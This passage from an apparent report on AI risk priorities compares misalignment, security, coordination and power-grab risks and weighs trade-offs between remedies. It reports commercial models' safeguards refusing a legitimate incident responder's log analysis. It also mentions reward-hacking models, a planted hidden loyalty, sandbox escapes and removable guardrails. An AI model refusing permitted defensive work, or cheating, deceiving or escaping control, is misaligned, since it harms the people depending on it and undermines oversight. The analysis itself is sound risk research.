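The next table applies the test to the four sources and to selfish human aims. It leaves out loss of control, because people can reduce that risk only by working on its causes.

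| Source | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned values | Needed for most kinds of AI takeover | Some fixes work in tests, but nobody can train a model that never cheats | Lowest: hundreds of researchers and the largest grant |
| Security failure | Helps thieves, misusers and rogue agents | Known methods can stop many attacks, but not the best state hackers | High outside the companies |
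| Coordination failure | Raises several risks at once | Depends on a few companies and governments | Moderate: some funders specialise in it |
| Selfish human aims | Could lead to permanent dictatorship | Some checks are cheap, but leaders must accept limits on themselves | Highest: tens of people |

An extra person may therefore do more good working on power grabs than on alignment, even if misalignment is the bigger danger. But it is easy to exaggerate how neglected a problem is. Judges, journalists and election officials help to prevent power grabs, though they aren't counted as AI safety staff. Companies also employ security engineers who do not appear in McAleese's list. Alignment has fewer helpers of this kind, although engineers who make commercial models more reliable do some of the same work as alignment researchers.

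Scale is hard to compare as well. In the takeover example, solving misalignment would remove 3 points of risk, and so would solving the problem of failed safeguards, but solving both would still remove only 3. A funder who scored the two problems separately would count the same benefit twice. 80,000 Hours adds that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve, so multiplying the scores overstates the real differences between problems.

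### When one remedy undermines another

Better alignment could make AI more useful to people with bad aims, partly because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, many alignment methods work for almost any goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who preferred answers that helped terrorists could use the same method. The inventors of constitutional AI, a variant in which a model does the comparing, acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

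The danger depends on who has access. Anyone who can use a model can try to persuade it to break its rules, but retraining it requires permission to adjust it, and changing its internal workings directly usually requires access to the weights. Good security therefore reduces the conflict, except when the developer's leaders have the bad aims.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its users' goals at one moment, from dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals change as its users' goals do. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover because the system's goals do not drift away from those of its users. It also allows longer and more elaborate misuse. Making a system easy to correct has the same drawback, since whoever can correct it can also give it a new purpose.

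Developers could in principle align a system with everyone's interests, so that it refused to help one group dominate the rest, but whoever controls its training could undo this. Some safety work largely avoids the problem. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable on strange or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without making it more obedient. The two philosophers call their overall conclusion "necessarily speculative".

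Even if they are right, alignment research may still be worthwhile. In the example, halving misalignment lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points. If more obedient AI also raised the chance of a power grab from 1.5% to 2%, the net reduction would be 1 point. The side effect would have to be three times as large to cancel the benefit.

Secrecy creates a different conflict. If fewer people have access to a model, fewer can steal it, but fewer can notice that it is deceiving its developers or that the chief executive is using it for a plot. Companies can reduce the conflict by showing secrets to a few outside evaluators who are allowed to publish their conclusions, as Anthropic did with METR, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

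A single national project could end a race between companies and might be easier to guard than several laboratories. It would also give very few people control of the strongest AI and remove the rivals most able to expose abuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The program was meant to win a race with other countries, so such a project could concentrate power at home without ending the most dangerous competition.

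Publishing model weights does roughly the opposite. It spreads power and lets independent researchers study the model, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

### The safeguards that blocked the defenders

In the response to the July attack, one protection got in the way of another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

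Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* says the tools that refused were OpenAI's, while Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says Hugging Face did not name the provider.

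The safeguards seem to have done little damage in this case because Hugging Face had the skill and the computers to use another model, but a hospital under attack might lack them. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures. An obvious compromise is to let verified investigators past the filters, but Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered a way to do this, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Other companies would need to apply before an attack, since few will have time for an identity check during one.

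Open-weight models are an alternative, but Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, conceded that the instructions and software that restrain OpenAI's commercial models are harder to impose on everyone who uses an open one, Defense One reports. ThreatDown, which sells security products, told SecureWorld that it had found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers described them as free of guardrails. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days.

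### Measures that reduce several risks at once

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without increasing the other. They suggest less racing, outside assessment before release, clear liability for harm and customer identity checks. They think rules and institutions are more likely than technical methods to qualify, and see this as a reason to give them more weight. That is plausible, but they support it with arguments rather than measurements, and the evidence for particular measures varies widely.

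Checking training data looks promising because it could expose problems with different origins. It revealed that OpenAI had rewarded cheating, it could detect the hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's small models, and it might uncover sabotage. Nobody has yet shown that it would catch all these problems in a leading model before the model caused harm.

Limits on access to model weights and on outgoing data hinder both spies and rogue AI agents, and they draw on long experience in computer security. If several people had to approve any large use of an internal model, an executive who planned to misuse it would need accomplices. But this rule is untested, and an executive could change it unless someone outside the company was watching.

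Rival companies could inspect each other. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a $5–20 million prize for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier developers, which would look for risks such as leaks and sandbox escapes. Inspections might also ease competition by reassuring each company about its rivals, though this is only a hope so far.

Some defences work whoever the attacker is. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would obstruct a terrorist, a state or an AI system that had escaped. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected screening to help a great deal in combination with safeguards on models. 80,000 Hours also recommends testing waste water for genetic material that is spreading rapidly, storing protective equipment for essential workers and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Coefficient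 Giving has raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. These defences do nothing about cyberattacks or coups, but they help protect against biological attacks, which both misaligned systems and malicious people could use to cause mass death.

Slower development would give people more time for all of this work, as Anthropic's six-week delay did for its security repairs. But alignment researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so a slowdown could delay their progress too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this serious objection while arguing against racing. The objection doesn't apply to fixing a network or screening DNA orders, where extra time is useful straight away.

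Finally, developers can combine protections so a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Three safeguards that each fail 30% of the time would fail together in under 3% of cases if their failures were independent. If all three had the same weakness, as OpenAI's sandboxes did when they shared a package service, they could fail together in up to 30% of cases.
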